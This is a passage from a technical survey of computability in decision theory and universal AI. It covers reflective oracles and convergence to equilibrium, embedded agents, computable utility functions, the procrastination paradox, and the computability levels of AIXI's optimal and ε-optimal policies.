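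In a single round of matching pennies, this produces the equilibrium. If the matcher favoured heads, the mismatcher would strictly prefer tails, and the matcher would then strictly prefer tails too. The only consistent oracle makes both players indifferent and has each choose heads with probability 1/2.

The class contains every computable environment, as well as environments that contain other Bayesian agents with priors over the same class. With the limit-computable oracle, every environment in the class is limit-computable.

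### What do the players converge to?

Wyeth and colleagues prove that this class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which the 2016 paper had suggested but not shown. Suppose the players know the rules of a computable repeated game, see each other's moves and start with the dominating mixture as their belief about every opponent. If each player responds optimally to its beliefs, then with probability 1, for every ε > 0, play eventually resembles play in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

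To explain why Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, Wyeth and colleagues list four properties that no class of strategies can have together in games like matching pennies:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, keep it in the class.
- For some ε > 0, every strategy that randomises has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only takes actions that the original takes with probability above ε.
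- The class always contains an approximate best response.

The new class lacks the third property. Suppose the programs that use the oracle are numbered, and consider a strategy that in round t queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite. This strategy is in the class. But any deterministic strategy in the class is the t-th program for some t, and in round t it takes an action that the new strategy never takes in that round.

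Adding a small random real number to each payoff creates another known obstacle. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal values, so optimal players do not randomise, and in matching pennies they cannot both predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs to make two values exactly equal. But the restriction to a countable class limits the result. A randomly perturbed payoff is almost surely uncomputable, so the theorem covers almost none of the perturbed games, although each has computable games arbitrarily close to it.

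If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher that repeats heads, heads, tails forever and a mismatcher that always plays heads. Both are Bayesian, have priors that give weight to the truth, and act optimally by their own beliefs. But each believes that any departure from its routine would very probably bring zero reward forever, so the mismatcher never tries anything else and wins a third of the rounds when it could win them all.

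Thompson sampling avoids this failure. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. The random draws make it try actions that a Bayes-optimal agent would avoid. Leike and colleagues show that, for some limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1 for every ε > 0. This holds in every computable game with finitely many players and actions, even if the game never repeats. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contains the proofs.

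Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to be computable and add up to 1, because otherwise drawing an environment from the prior may never finish. The usual weights based on program length do not meet this requirement.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It compares an agent with the best it could still achieve given its own history, so an agent whose exploration has led it into a permanent trap satisfies the guarantee trivially. Players also need not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

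### Agents that predict their own actions

These agents have a model of the environment and a separate policy. Meulemans and colleagues instead study embedded agents, whose hypotheses describe whole universes. Each hypothesis predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent's actions are evidence about which universe it is in. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it.

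This changes what counts as a best response. Suppose mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An embedded agent believes that the other player is similar and that, whether the agent cooperates or defects, the other player will do the same with probability 0.8. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 · 3 = 2.4, and defecting has 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5 = 1.8, so the agent cooperates. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always expects more from defecting.

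The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory recommends defection, because neither player's choice influences the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view by appeal to simplicity. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so a universal prior favours similarity between agents. They prove that such a prior always makes the agent's policy and its environment informative about each other.

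An agent that plans with Solomonoff's prior over both actions and observations still falls outside its own class of hypotheses, so predicting the two together does not by itself provide a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, and also with the reflective universal inductor, a new kind of universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists.

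Embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, an agent that always cooperates never observes what its twin would do if the agent defected, so whether it expects the twin to defect too depends on its prior. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents requires further conditions.

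### Which reflective oracle?

Many different oracles satisfy the definition. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The definition allows the oracle to return "yes" always, never or exactly half the time.

The same freedom appears in games. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or right side of the road, and both gain only if they choose the same side. This game has three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of a one-round game like this, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. The choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour one over another.

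The convergence theorems also assume that all players use the same oracle. Otherwise, one player's strategy may lie outside the class that another considers. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. I think this is the most serious weakness of the solution, because players need a grain of truth only if they cannot simply agree on what to do, yet a shared oracle already coordinates their beliefs.

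Limit-computability does not remove the choice, because the search by Leike and colleagues may converge to different oracles depending on the order in which it tries the tables. Players could agree on an order, but they would still have to act on provisional answers, so Sterkenburg's objection about when to stop also applies.

It is also unclear how much the choice of reflective oracle matters. An oracle can assign any probabilities to a program that never prints anything, so every measure is computable with some reflective oracle, including measures that are not limit-computable. Every computable measure is computable with every reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether this is true of any other measure.

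## Which preferences have a computable utility function?

To choose actions, an agent needs preferences as well as beliefs. Expected utility theory represents preferences by a function from complete histories to numbers. A program that computes such a function stops after reading a finite beginning of the history, so the function must be continuous. If the function is computable and there are only finitely many actions and observations, a program can also calculate in advance, for every ε > 0, a horizon after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε.

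### A horizon for every ε

Suppose a program computes a utility function u. We run it at precision ε/2 on finite strings of symbols, and call a string unfinished if the program reads all of it and then needs another symbol. Suppose there were unfinished strings of every length. Since there are only finitely many symbols, infinitely many of these strings would begin with the same symbol. Infinitely many of those would also share a second symbol, and so on. This argument, known as König's lemma, would give an infinite history on which the program never stops. But the program computes u for every history, so for some length n, no string of length n is unfinished.

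We can find n by testing all strings of length 1, then all strings of length 2, and so on. If two histories agree for the first n symbols, the program prints the same number for both. Each true utility is within ε/2 of that number, so the two utilities differ by at most ε.

Conversely, the utility function is computable if a program can compute the horizon for any ε and the utility of any history that ends in endless 0s. To find the utility of an arbitrary history to within ε, we read the history as far as the horizon for ε/2, replace the rest with 0s, and compute the utility of the result to within ε/2.

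A computable utility function of this kind is also bounded, because a history's beginning, up to the horizon for ε = 1, determines its utility to within 1, and there are only finitely many such beginnings. This excludes the St. Petersburg gamble, which yields 2ⁿ units of utility if a coin first lands heads on toss n, and so has infinite expected utility. No computable function can assign these utilities, because they grow without limit as the initial run of tails gets longer, while the history of endless tails must have a finite utility.

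With infinitely many possible observations, a computable utility function may have no single horizon. Suppose the first observation is a natural number k, and the utility is the reward that arrives k days later. A program can compute this by reading k and then reading the reward k days later, but no single horizon is long enough for every k.

### Sorting some familiar utilities

Discounted reward with weights 2⁻ᵗ and rewards between 0 and 1 is computable. The rewards after step n contribute at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the horizon for ε = 0.001 is 10 steps.

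A utility function can be uncomputable even if a program can compute each weight. H encodes the halting problem, and H(t) is its lower bound at stage t. If the weight of step t is H(t) − H(t − 1), every weight is an exact fraction and the utility is continuous. But the history in which every reward is 1 has utility H. This utility function is only lower semicomputable, because no program can calculate how much weight remains after a given step.

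Suppose the agent has a button. The utility function that is 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise is lower semicomputable but not computable, as we saw for the appearance of a 1. In the procrastination paradox, pressing the button on any day brings 10 units of utility and never pressing it brings −10, which is the same function on a different scale. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but it loses 20 units if it waits forever. The opposite preference, that the button is never pressed, is upper semicomputable. The preference that the button is pressed exactly once is limit-computable but neither lower nor upper semicomputable, since a program that reads the history may change its guess from 0 to 1 at the first press and back to 0 at the second.

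"The button is pressed infinitely often" is not even limit-computable. Suppose a program read the history and made guesses that always converged to the right value. We could then construct a history on which the guesses never converge. We write 0s, for days without a press, until a guess falls below 1/3, then 1s, for days with a press, until a guess rises above 2/3, and repeat. Each run must end, because the right value would be 0 if we wrote 0s forever and 1 if we wrote 1s forever.

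The same construction works for long-run average reward, with rewards of 0 and 1 in place of presses. The average over the first n steps may not converge as n grows, so we can define the utility as the highest number q such that, for every ε > 0, the averages eventually stay above q − ε. If the averages converge, a program can use them as its guesses, and these converge to the utility. But no program's guesses converge to the utility on every history.

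| Utility of a history | Grade | What a finite beginning settles |
|---|---|---|
| discounted reward with weights 2⁻ᵗ | computable | the utility to within 2⁻ⁿ after n steps |
| the button is pressed at some time | lower semicomputable | the utility, once there is a press |
| the button is never pressed | upper semicomputable | the utility, once there is a press |
| the button is pressed exactly once | limit-computable | the utility, once there are two presses |
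| long-run average reward | not limit-computable | nothing |
| the button is pressed infinitely often | not limit-computable | nothing |

### From preferences to a utility function

So far we have started with the utility function. Decision theorists usually start with preferences and derive the utility function from them. In the best-known theorem of this kind, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent ranks gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The ranking must satisfy three axioms:

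- The agent can compare any two gambles, with ties allowed, and its preferences are transitive.
- If Q is at least as good as P, then a chance of Q and otherwise R is at least as good as the same chance of P and otherwise R.
- If Q lies between P and R, then some mixture of P and R is no better than Q, and some mixture is no worse.

A ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms exactly when it orders them by the expected value of some utility function u. The only utility functions that give the same ranking are those of the form au + b, for any numbers a > 0 and b.

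The classical theorem does not provide a way to calculate the utility function u when there are infinitely many outcomes. A scientist would need one to predict an agent's choices by calculating expected utilities. *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild) gives a condition under which a program can find u from the ranking.

The theorem requires a countable list of simple outcomes that come arbitrarily close to every outcome, and a program that can compute the distance between any two of them. For histories, the simple outcomes can be those that end in endless 0s, and two histories are close if they agree for a long time before differing. A simple gamble gives rational probabilities to finitely many simple outcomes. Lopez-Wild calls a preference computable continuous if it meets two conditions. First, if one gamble is strictly better than another, it remains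 so after any small enough change to either. Second, for each simple gamble, a program can list small regions that together contain exactly the gambles that are strictly better, and can do the same for those that are strictly worse, but it never has to confirm a tie.

To compute u, we choose two simple gambles, R and a better one S, and give them utilities 0 and 1. Suppose a gamble P is better than R and worse than S. We compare P with mixtures that give S with probability q and R otherwise, and so have utility q. If P is better than the mixture for q = 0.62 and worse than the one for q = 0.63, its utility lies between those numbers. The comparison at q = 0.625 might never finish, because P might be exactly as good as that mixture, so we run the comparisons in parallel and use whichever finish.

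If a gamble P is better than S, we compare S with mixtures of P and R. For example, P has utility 2 if an even chance of P or R is exactly as good as S. If P is worse than R, we compare R with mixtures of P and S. An outcome has the same utility as the gamble that gives it for certain.

Every other computable utility function for the same preferences has the form au + b, where a > 0 and b are computable. Therefore, unless the agent is indifferent between all gambles, its preferences also have uncomputable utility functions, such as H · u. We ask only whether at least one of the utility functions is computable.

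The preferences behind the procrastination paradox have no computable utility function. They satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since they rank gambles by expected utility. But a computable utility function must be continuous, and these preferences are discontinuous. "Press on day n" has utility 10 for every n, yet as n grows these histories approach "never press", which has utility −10. Rescaling the utility function cannot remove this jump.

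### Does the converse hold?

Lopez-Wild proves a partial converse for outcome spaces that are computably compact. In such a space, whenever a program lists infinitely many regions that together cover the space, we can calculate how many of them are enough. The space of histories whose symbols come from a finite set has this property, by the same argument that gave us the horizon. The preferences on this space that have a computable utility function are exactly the computable continuous ones that satisfy the axioms.

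Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse needs compactness. The converse holds exactly when the utility function u is bounded. The published proof uses compactness only to find a computable bound on u, which lets a program compute expected utilities. If u is bounded, any whole number greater than the absolute value of every utility is such a bound.

The converse fails if u is unbounded. Suppose the utility of money equals the amount in dollars. A gamble that pays n dollars with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing has expected utility 1 for every n. As n grows, the gamble approaches getting nothing for sure, which has utility 0, so the preference is discontinuous. Some gambles over unlimited amounts of money also have no finite expected utility. The theorem therefore applies to agents with preferences over all distributions of money only if their utility for money is bounded.

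The theorem is also limited to gambles with known chances. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from choices among uncertain prospects, and Lopez-Wild leaves a computable version to future work.

### Computable choices and computable demand

Economists had studied related questions for decades. Kramer showed in 1974 that a machine with a fixed, finite memory cannot always make rational choices when there are infinitely many alternatives. *Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981) argues that a similar limit applies to Turing machines. A choice function takes a menu of options and returns the best of them. In Lewis's model, some program can decide which options the agent chooses from any one menu, but no single program can match every menu to its choices unless the choice function is trivial. Lewis therefore distinguishes between representing rational choice and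 realising it.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Let the options be the natural numbers, with 0 the worst and all the others equally good. For each n, the n-th menu contains 0, and it also contains t if the n-th program halts at exactly step t. A program can compute the utilities and decide whether a given number is on a given menu. But 0 is the best option on the n-th menu exactly when the n-th program never halts, so no program can find the best option on every menu. Every menu is finite, but the program can only test whether a given number is on it. If it had a complete list of the options, it could compare them.

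Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, prove a more positive result for consumers who choose among bundles of goods whose quantities are computable numbers. A preference is computable if a program, given programs for the quantities in two bundles, can confirm that the first bundle is better whenever it is. They prove that every computable preference has a computable utility function and that every computable utility function gives a computable preference. They do not have to assume that preferences are continuous, because every computable preference on these bundles is continuous.

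Gérard Debreu's classical construction doesn't carry over directly to computable mathematics. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) gives a case in which his theorem fails there. Richter and Wong point out that the usual construction requires a program to recognise ties, which it generally cannot do, so they use only strict preferences. They match a suitable list of rational bundles with the fractions between 0 and 1 so that better bundles get larger fractions. A bundle's utility is then the greatest lower bound of the fractions for the listed bundles better than it, or 1 if no bundle is better.

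Even if a utility function is computable, there may be no computable best bundle within a budget. Richter and Wong show that a computable best bundle always exists if the utility function is also quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

A consumer's purchases can also reveal a computable utility function. If a consumer buys x when y was affordable, the purchase reveals that they prefer x to y. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that these comparisons never form a cycle. If a finite number of computable observations satisfy the axiom, and the consumer spends all their income in each, then some computable utility function explains the purchases.

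With infinitely many observations, a consumer's demand function can be computable and satisfy the Strong Axiom even though the consumer has no computable utility function. Richter and Wong describe such a case. The consumer's choices reveal that some bundle x is better than a bundle y, and that y is better than each of a sequence of bundles that converge to x. Any utility function that explained these choices would have to jump at x, so it could not be computable.

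### Does an agent need to evaluate complete histories?

A utility function is usually required to be computable because the agent has to use it. Richter and Wong write in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, "I can't use a preference that I can't compute." Demski (2020) replies in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent needs only the expected utilities of the events it is considering, and never has to evaluate a complete history. A program may be able to compute these expected utilities even when the utility function is uncomputable.

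Demski argues against a view called reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, and the agent's values are a computable function of such worlds. If the agent values beauty, for example, the utility function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. Demski thinks that a procrastination utility may be a legitimate preference and that excluding it counts against the view.

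The alternative is a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It starts from events, which the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not", and does not assume that there are any complete worlds. Each event E has a probability P(E) and a desirability U(E). If A is another event that may or may not happen along with E, the desirability of E must be the weighted average

U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E).

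In the standard approach, U(E) is the expected utility of the worlds in which E happens. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework instead takes U(E) as basic, and U(E) need not be derived from any function on worlds.

Demski applies this idea to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent gives probability 2^(−(t+1)) to first pressing the button on day t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and probability 1/2 to never pressing it. If it has not pressed the button by the end of day 1, the remaining probabilities are 1/4 for pressing it later and 1/2 for never pressing it. The desirability of this situation is

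[10 · 1/4 + (−10) · 1/2] / (3/4) ≈ −3.3.

After n days without a press, the agent's probability of ever pressing the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so after three days its expected utility is about −7.8. A program can compute all these numbers, although the utility function is uncomputable. The agent presses the button at once because doing so is worth 10.

This example shows that expected utilities can be computable even when the utility function is not. The same calculation works with an ordinary probability measure on histories and a lower semicomputable utility, so the example does not show that we must give up complete worlds. Demski acknowledges this, and later described the contrast between the two views as a false dichotomy that combined three separate points: beliefs can be about events, values can also be about events, and uncomputable utilities look less strange if we start with expected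 values.

Many decision theorists would also reject the premise that an agent has to use its utility function. Lopez-Wild cites James Joyce, who holds that expected utility theory describes what makes a choice right and does not require anyone to calculate. On Joyce's view, it is enough that a third party who knew the agent's preferences could represent them with a utility function.

### Kosoy's halting button

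Vanessa Kosoy questions both parts of this case in a later review of Demski's essay. She agrees that values should not depend on a complete physical description, since the agent would have to redefine them whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at a solution. She is also not convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and would prefer to understand agents with computable utilities thoroughly first.

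Her main objection is that expected utilities may be no easier to compute than the utility function. Suppose fair coin tosses supply a random program to a universal machine, which reads at most one toss per step. The button is pressed on round n if and only if the program halts at step n.

The resulting distribution over histories is computable. By step n, the machine has read at most n tosses, so we can run it for n steps on each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses. If it halts at exactly step n on kₙ of them, the probability that the press comes on round n is pₙ = kₙ/2ⁿ. We can also generate a history quickly by tossing coins and simulating one step of the machine per round.

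The probability that the button is ever pressed is p₁ + p₂ + …, the total probability that the machine halts. This is Chaitin's number, Ω. No program can compute Ω, for the same reason that none can compute H. At the start, the expected procrastination utility is 10 · Ω − 10 · (1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too.

Waiting does not help. Let sₙ = p₁ + … + pₙ, which a program can calculate exactly. If there has been no press after n rounds, the probability of a later press is

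c = (Ω − sₙ)/(1 − sₙ).

If a program could compute c for even one n, we could use it to compute Ω = sₙ + c · (1 − sₙ). So the agent's expected utility is uncomputable on every round until the button is pressed.

Kosoy also asks how often an uncomputable utility function would have computable expected values. For the button utility and a computable prior, this depends only on the initial probability that the button is ever pressed. If that probability is computable, so is the expected utility after every finite history with positive probability. For each string x of length n, a program can approximate from below the probability that the history begins with x and the button is pressed at some time. These probabilities add up to the initial probability, so if it is computable, they are too, just as a lower semicomputable measure is. The initial probability is 1/2 in Demski's example and Ω in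 Kosoy's.

The condition is easy to violate. If a prior gives a press a computable probability, mixing in Kosoy's distribution with weight 1/1000 changes that probability to 0.001 · Ω plus a computable number, which is uncomputable. An agent that gives weight to many computable hypotheses will therefore often lack computable expected utilities of this kind. Kosoy's example shows that computable beliefs do not guarantee computable expected values when the utility function is uncomputable, but it doesn't refute Demski's claim that a rational agent needs only computable expected values. Computable beliefs do guarantee them when the utility function is computable on histories with finitely many symbols, because the agent can ignore everything beyond the horizon.

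### Certain that the button will be pressed

Expected values can remain computable even in Kosoy's example if the agent's beliefs need not be countably additive. The Jeffrey–Bolker averaging rule does not by itself require countable additivity, because it splits an event into only two parts at a time. Like the finitely additive agent described earlier, an agent that satisfied only this rule could agree with Kosoy's distribution about every finite history and still give probability 1 to the button being pressed at some time.

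This agent's expected utility is 10 at the start and after any number of rounds without a press, so a program can compute it easily. But the agent remains certain that the button will be pressed, even if it never is. If the agent could press the button itself and gained a little from each day it waited, it would wait forever and end up with the worst outcome.

Demski accepts a similar risk. The version of the proposal that Demski favours replaces the utility function with revisable estimates like the prices of a logical inductor. Demski notes that when delay has real benefits, such an agent might procrastinate forever while coherently believing that it will stop. Computable expected values are therefore not enough to ensure that an agent gets what it wants. Kosoy's preference for computable utilities avoids this failure, but at the cost of excluding some preferences that are easy to understand,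 such as wanting a task to be finished eventually. (Discontinuous utilities can also leave an agent with no optimal policy.)

### When the outcomes are programs

Suppose each of an agent's options is to run a particular program, and the agent cares only about the program's behaviour. Behaviour includes the symbols the program prints and whether it halts, but not how long it takes. Two programs with the same behaviour should then have the same utility. By a version of Rice's theorem, any computable utility function with this property gives every program the same utility.

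To prove this, suppose U is such a function and is not constant. Let L be a program that runs forever without printing anything. Then some program p has a utility that differs from U(L) by at least some d > 0. For each n, we write a program Cₙ that silently runs the n-th program and, if that program halts, does whatever p does. Cₙ therefore behaves like p if the n-th program halts and like L otherwise. We could then find out whether the n-th program halts by computing U(Cₙ) to within d/3, which is impossible because no program can solve the halting problem.

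The theorem does not cover utilities that depend on running time. A program can check, for example, whether another program halts within a million steps. The theorem also does not conflict with the earlier examples, because evaluating a program from its text is harder than evaluating a history one can read. Suppose a program's utility is the sum of the symbols it prints, weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. This utility is not computable for programs in general, because we cannot tell whether a program will print another symbol. It is computable for programs that we know will print forever, since we can run them as far as the horizon. Even for those programs, no computable utility function can determine whether a 1 will ever appear.

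## Can the agent compute expected values and choose the best action?

Suppose an agent has finitely many actions and observations, a computable utility function, and a computable measure as its belief about how the environment responds to its actions. A program can then compute the expected utility of any computable policy. It can also compute the best attainable value to within ε, by listing the finitely many plans that reach the horizon and taking the highest value among them. But the agent needs an action that attains the best value exactly, and no program can always find one.

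If we know two numbers to within δ, the larger estimate is within δ of the larger number, even if we can't tell which number is larger. To find out which is larger, we have to improve the estimates until the gap between them exceeds the possible error, which never happens if the numbers are equal. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) studies agents like AIXI whose hypotheses are all programs that are sure to respond. For these agents, comparing actions is the only step that may never finish.

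Without a horizon, a program may be unable to evaluate policies. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with two possible worlds that differ in one hidden bit. In each round, the agent can wait or reveal the bit. For each program, there is a computable policy that simulates the program one step per round and reveals the bit if the program halts. Suppose an objective depends only on what a policy eventually reveals, and rates revealing the bit above waiting forever. No program can compute this objective for every computable policy, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

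### Why ties matter

Suppose one action is worth 1/2, and another is worth 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ if the n-th program halts at step t and 1/2 if it never halts. We can compute both values to any precision by simulating the program for long enough. But a program that could decide, for every n, whether the two values are equal would solve the halting problem.

An agent does not need to recognise a tie, since both actions are equally good. Even so, some computable environments have no computable optimal policy. In one, the agent watches fair coin tosses until a 0 comes up, then chooses left or right, once. If n 1s came before the 0, the environment then runs the n-th program on the history before that choice, one step per round. If the program prints the action the agent did not choose, the agent receives a single reward of 1. There are no other rewards. Any computable policy is the n-th program for some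 n, so after n 1s and a 0 it receives no reward, while the other choice would have earned 1.

Leike and Hutter prove that a computable environment always has a limit-computable optimal policy. With a halting oracle, we can determine whether a search for a proof that right is better than left would ever stop. We choose right if it would and left otherwise, which is correct even if the two are tied.

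The difficulty disappears if the agent accepts an ε-optimal policy. At step t, it computes the value of each action to within ε · 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺²⁾ and takes the action with the highest estimate. That action's value is at most ε · 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ below the best action's, so the losses over all steps add up to at most ε/2. Leike and Hutter's proof keeps the tolerance fixed, which could let small losses add up to more than ε, but they note that the tolerance may shrink at any computable rate, which repairs the proof.

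Katayama removes ties differently, by choosing the last digits of each hypothesis's prior probability at random. Two different actions then have exactly equal values with probability 0, so every comparison almost surely finishes, though a close one may still take arbitrarily long. The resulting agent is exactly optimal under a prior slightly different from the intended one, and only nearly optimal under the intended prior.

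### Environments that may never respond

A semicomputable environment is one whose probabilities are only lower semicomputable. We can picture it as a program that tosses coins and responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It may calculate for any length of time before responding, and it may never respond. No round passes while it calculates, so a single reward can depend on whether some program ever halts.

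If rewards are nonnegative, the best attainable value after a history is a fraction whose numerator and denominator can both be approximated from below. The numerator's approximation rises as we simulate the environment for longer and look further ahead. The denominator is the probability of the history times the remaining discount weight. The fraction is therefore limit-computable, although its approximations may rise or fall.

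Every semicomputable environment therefore has a limit-computable ε-optimal policy. A program keeps a current action and switches only when another action's estimated value is higher by more than a small tolerance. Because the estimates converge, the program switches only finitely often, and its final choice is within the tolerance of the best. Without a tolerance, it might switch forever between two equally good actions as their estimates overtake each other.

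Exactly optimal policies can be harder to compute. Suppose the agent's observations specify a program, and a safe action gives reward 1 in every round. A risky action makes the environment sample a number i with probability 2⁻ⁱ and run the program on input i. If the program stops, the environment gives reward 1 in every round. Otherwise, it never responds again. The two actions are equally good exactly when the program stops on every input. An agent that takes the risky action in ties therefore decides whether the program stops on every input, a problem that is Π⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂. Leike and Hutter use an environment of this kind to prove that some optimal policies are Π⁰₂-hard, meaning a program with access to such a policy could decide every Π⁰₂ problem.

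That proof depends on how the agent breaks ties, because an agent that prefers the safe action would always take it. But in another environment, no limit-computable policy always chooses the best action, however it breaks ties. Coin tosses again determine a number n, and the agent chooses left or right. Each choice brings a single reward of 1 with some probability, and otherwise the environment never responds again. Both probabilities start at 1/4. The environment then runs the n-th guessing program, which repeatedly guesses which choice to make. Whenever the current guess is at least as good as the other choice, the environment raises the other choice's probability slightly above that of the guess, by smaller and smaller margins. The probabilities only rise, so they are lower semicomputable. If the guesses settle, they settle on the worse choice.

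### Do rewards count if the history ends?

The value formula so far counts each reward as soon as it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. Leike and Hutter call this the recursive value, because the value of a situation is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Hutter originally defined AIXI with an iterative value. For a lifetime of m steps, we multiply the total discounted reward of each history of length m by its probability and add the results. We then let m grow without limit.

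The two definitions agree if the environment is a measure. If it is not, the iterative value counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment never responds again, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. The first action's recursive value is a hundred times the second's, but its iterative value is 0, so an agent that maximises iterative value chooses the second. Leike and Hutter conclude that such an agent does not maximise expected reward.

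The iterative value is also harder to compute. Looking one step further ahead can add a reward, but it can also remove all the earlier rewards of a history that ends there. The total can therefore rise or fall as m grows, so we would need a limit even if we knew each total exactly. We need a second limit because we can only approximate each total from below. In Leike and Hutter's earlier paper, iterative and recursive agents with finite lifetimes are at the same levels.

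### The levels of AIXI

No program computes AIXI's policy, whichever universal machine we use to define its prior. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that some program does. They consider an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what this program would do, and the maximum reward of 1 in every round after the agent first deviates. The environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight w. As AIXI follows its policy and receives no reward, its expected value falls toward 0. But the environment still has weight at least w, and deviating in it would bring reward 1 forever, so deviating has expected value at least w. Eventually AIXI would prefer to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

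AIXI can remain incomputable even if an ε-optimal policy is acceptable. For one specially built universal prior, every policy within 1/9 of the optimum solves the halting problem. Most of the prior's weight is on an environment that presents a program and offers two actions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 in every round. The other gives a reward of 1 in every round if the program halts, and otherwise the environment never responds again. The remaining hypotheses have too little weight to change which action is better, and the values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8.

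Leike and Hutter also prove a stronger result for the iterative value. They change the second action so that in each round the environment runs the program on the next input and gives the reward only after the program stops. The iterative value counts only endless histories, so this action is worth more exactly when the program stops on every input. For this prior too, every policy within 1/9 of the optimum must choose the better action, so none is limit-computable.

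| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| knows a computable environment | limit-computable | computable |
| knows a semicomputable environment, recursive value | Δ⁰₃, sometimes Π⁰₂-hard | limit-computable, sometimes as hard as the halting problem |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ⁰₃, never computable | limit-computable, for some priors as hard as the halting problem |
| knows a semicomputable environment, iterative value | Δ⁰₄, sometimes Σ⁰₃-hard | Δ⁰₃, sometimes Π⁰₂-hard |
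| AIXI, iterative value | Δ⁰₄, for some priors Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, for some priors Π⁰₂-hard |

Leike and Hutter state in their abstract, without qualification, that AIXI is not limit-computable. Their proof covers only the iterative value with a specially built prior. Their results don't settle whether AIXI has a limit-computable optimal policy under the recursive value. The answer depends on how often AIXI faces exact ties between actions. If it faced them after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right choices for those histories, and exact optimality would be no harder than ε-optimality.

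The most useful entry in the table is the limit-computable ε-optimal policy for AIXI with the recursive value, which exists for every universal prior. Leike and Hutter wanted an ideal agent that ordinary programs can approach, and this policy is one. Like AIXI, it tends to explore too little, so they also construct a limit-computable agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough. In every computable environment, the gap between this second agent's value and the best attainable value converges to 0 on average over time, if the agent's horizon grows slowly enough.

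### Death or ignorance?

For a general utility function, what a history that breaks off is worth depends on what the missing probability means.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter propose that semimeasure loss is the agent's estimate of its own probability of dying. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this loss is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every reward lies between −1 and 0, an agent will seek death when it knows its environment.

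In the "perilous" environment from earlier, the safe action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 unless the interaction ends first, which has probability 1/2 each time. With weights 2⁻ᵗ, always choosing action 1 has value 1, and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 for action 1 and −(1/4 + 1/16 + …) = −1/3 for action 2, so the agent then prefers the risky action. If histories never ended, subtracting 3 would lower every value by the same amount and change no decision.

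Wyeth and Hutter develop the ignorance reading by replacing the semimeasure with the set of all probability measures that give every finite history at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. These measures differ in how they distribute the probability missing after a history x among the infinite continuations of x.

In an informal essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth gives reasons to doubt that the end of a history represents the agent's death. Under the universal prior, histories are likely to end after beginnings that have short descriptions, and many of these beginnings have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its history to end. It might predict blank observations from then on, or that its actions would no longer have any effect. Wyeth finds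 it more natural to treat the end of a program's output as a point where that model stops making predictions.

### The worst-case expectation

An agent whose belief is a set of measures needs a rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a nonnegative utility u and a semimeasure ν is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

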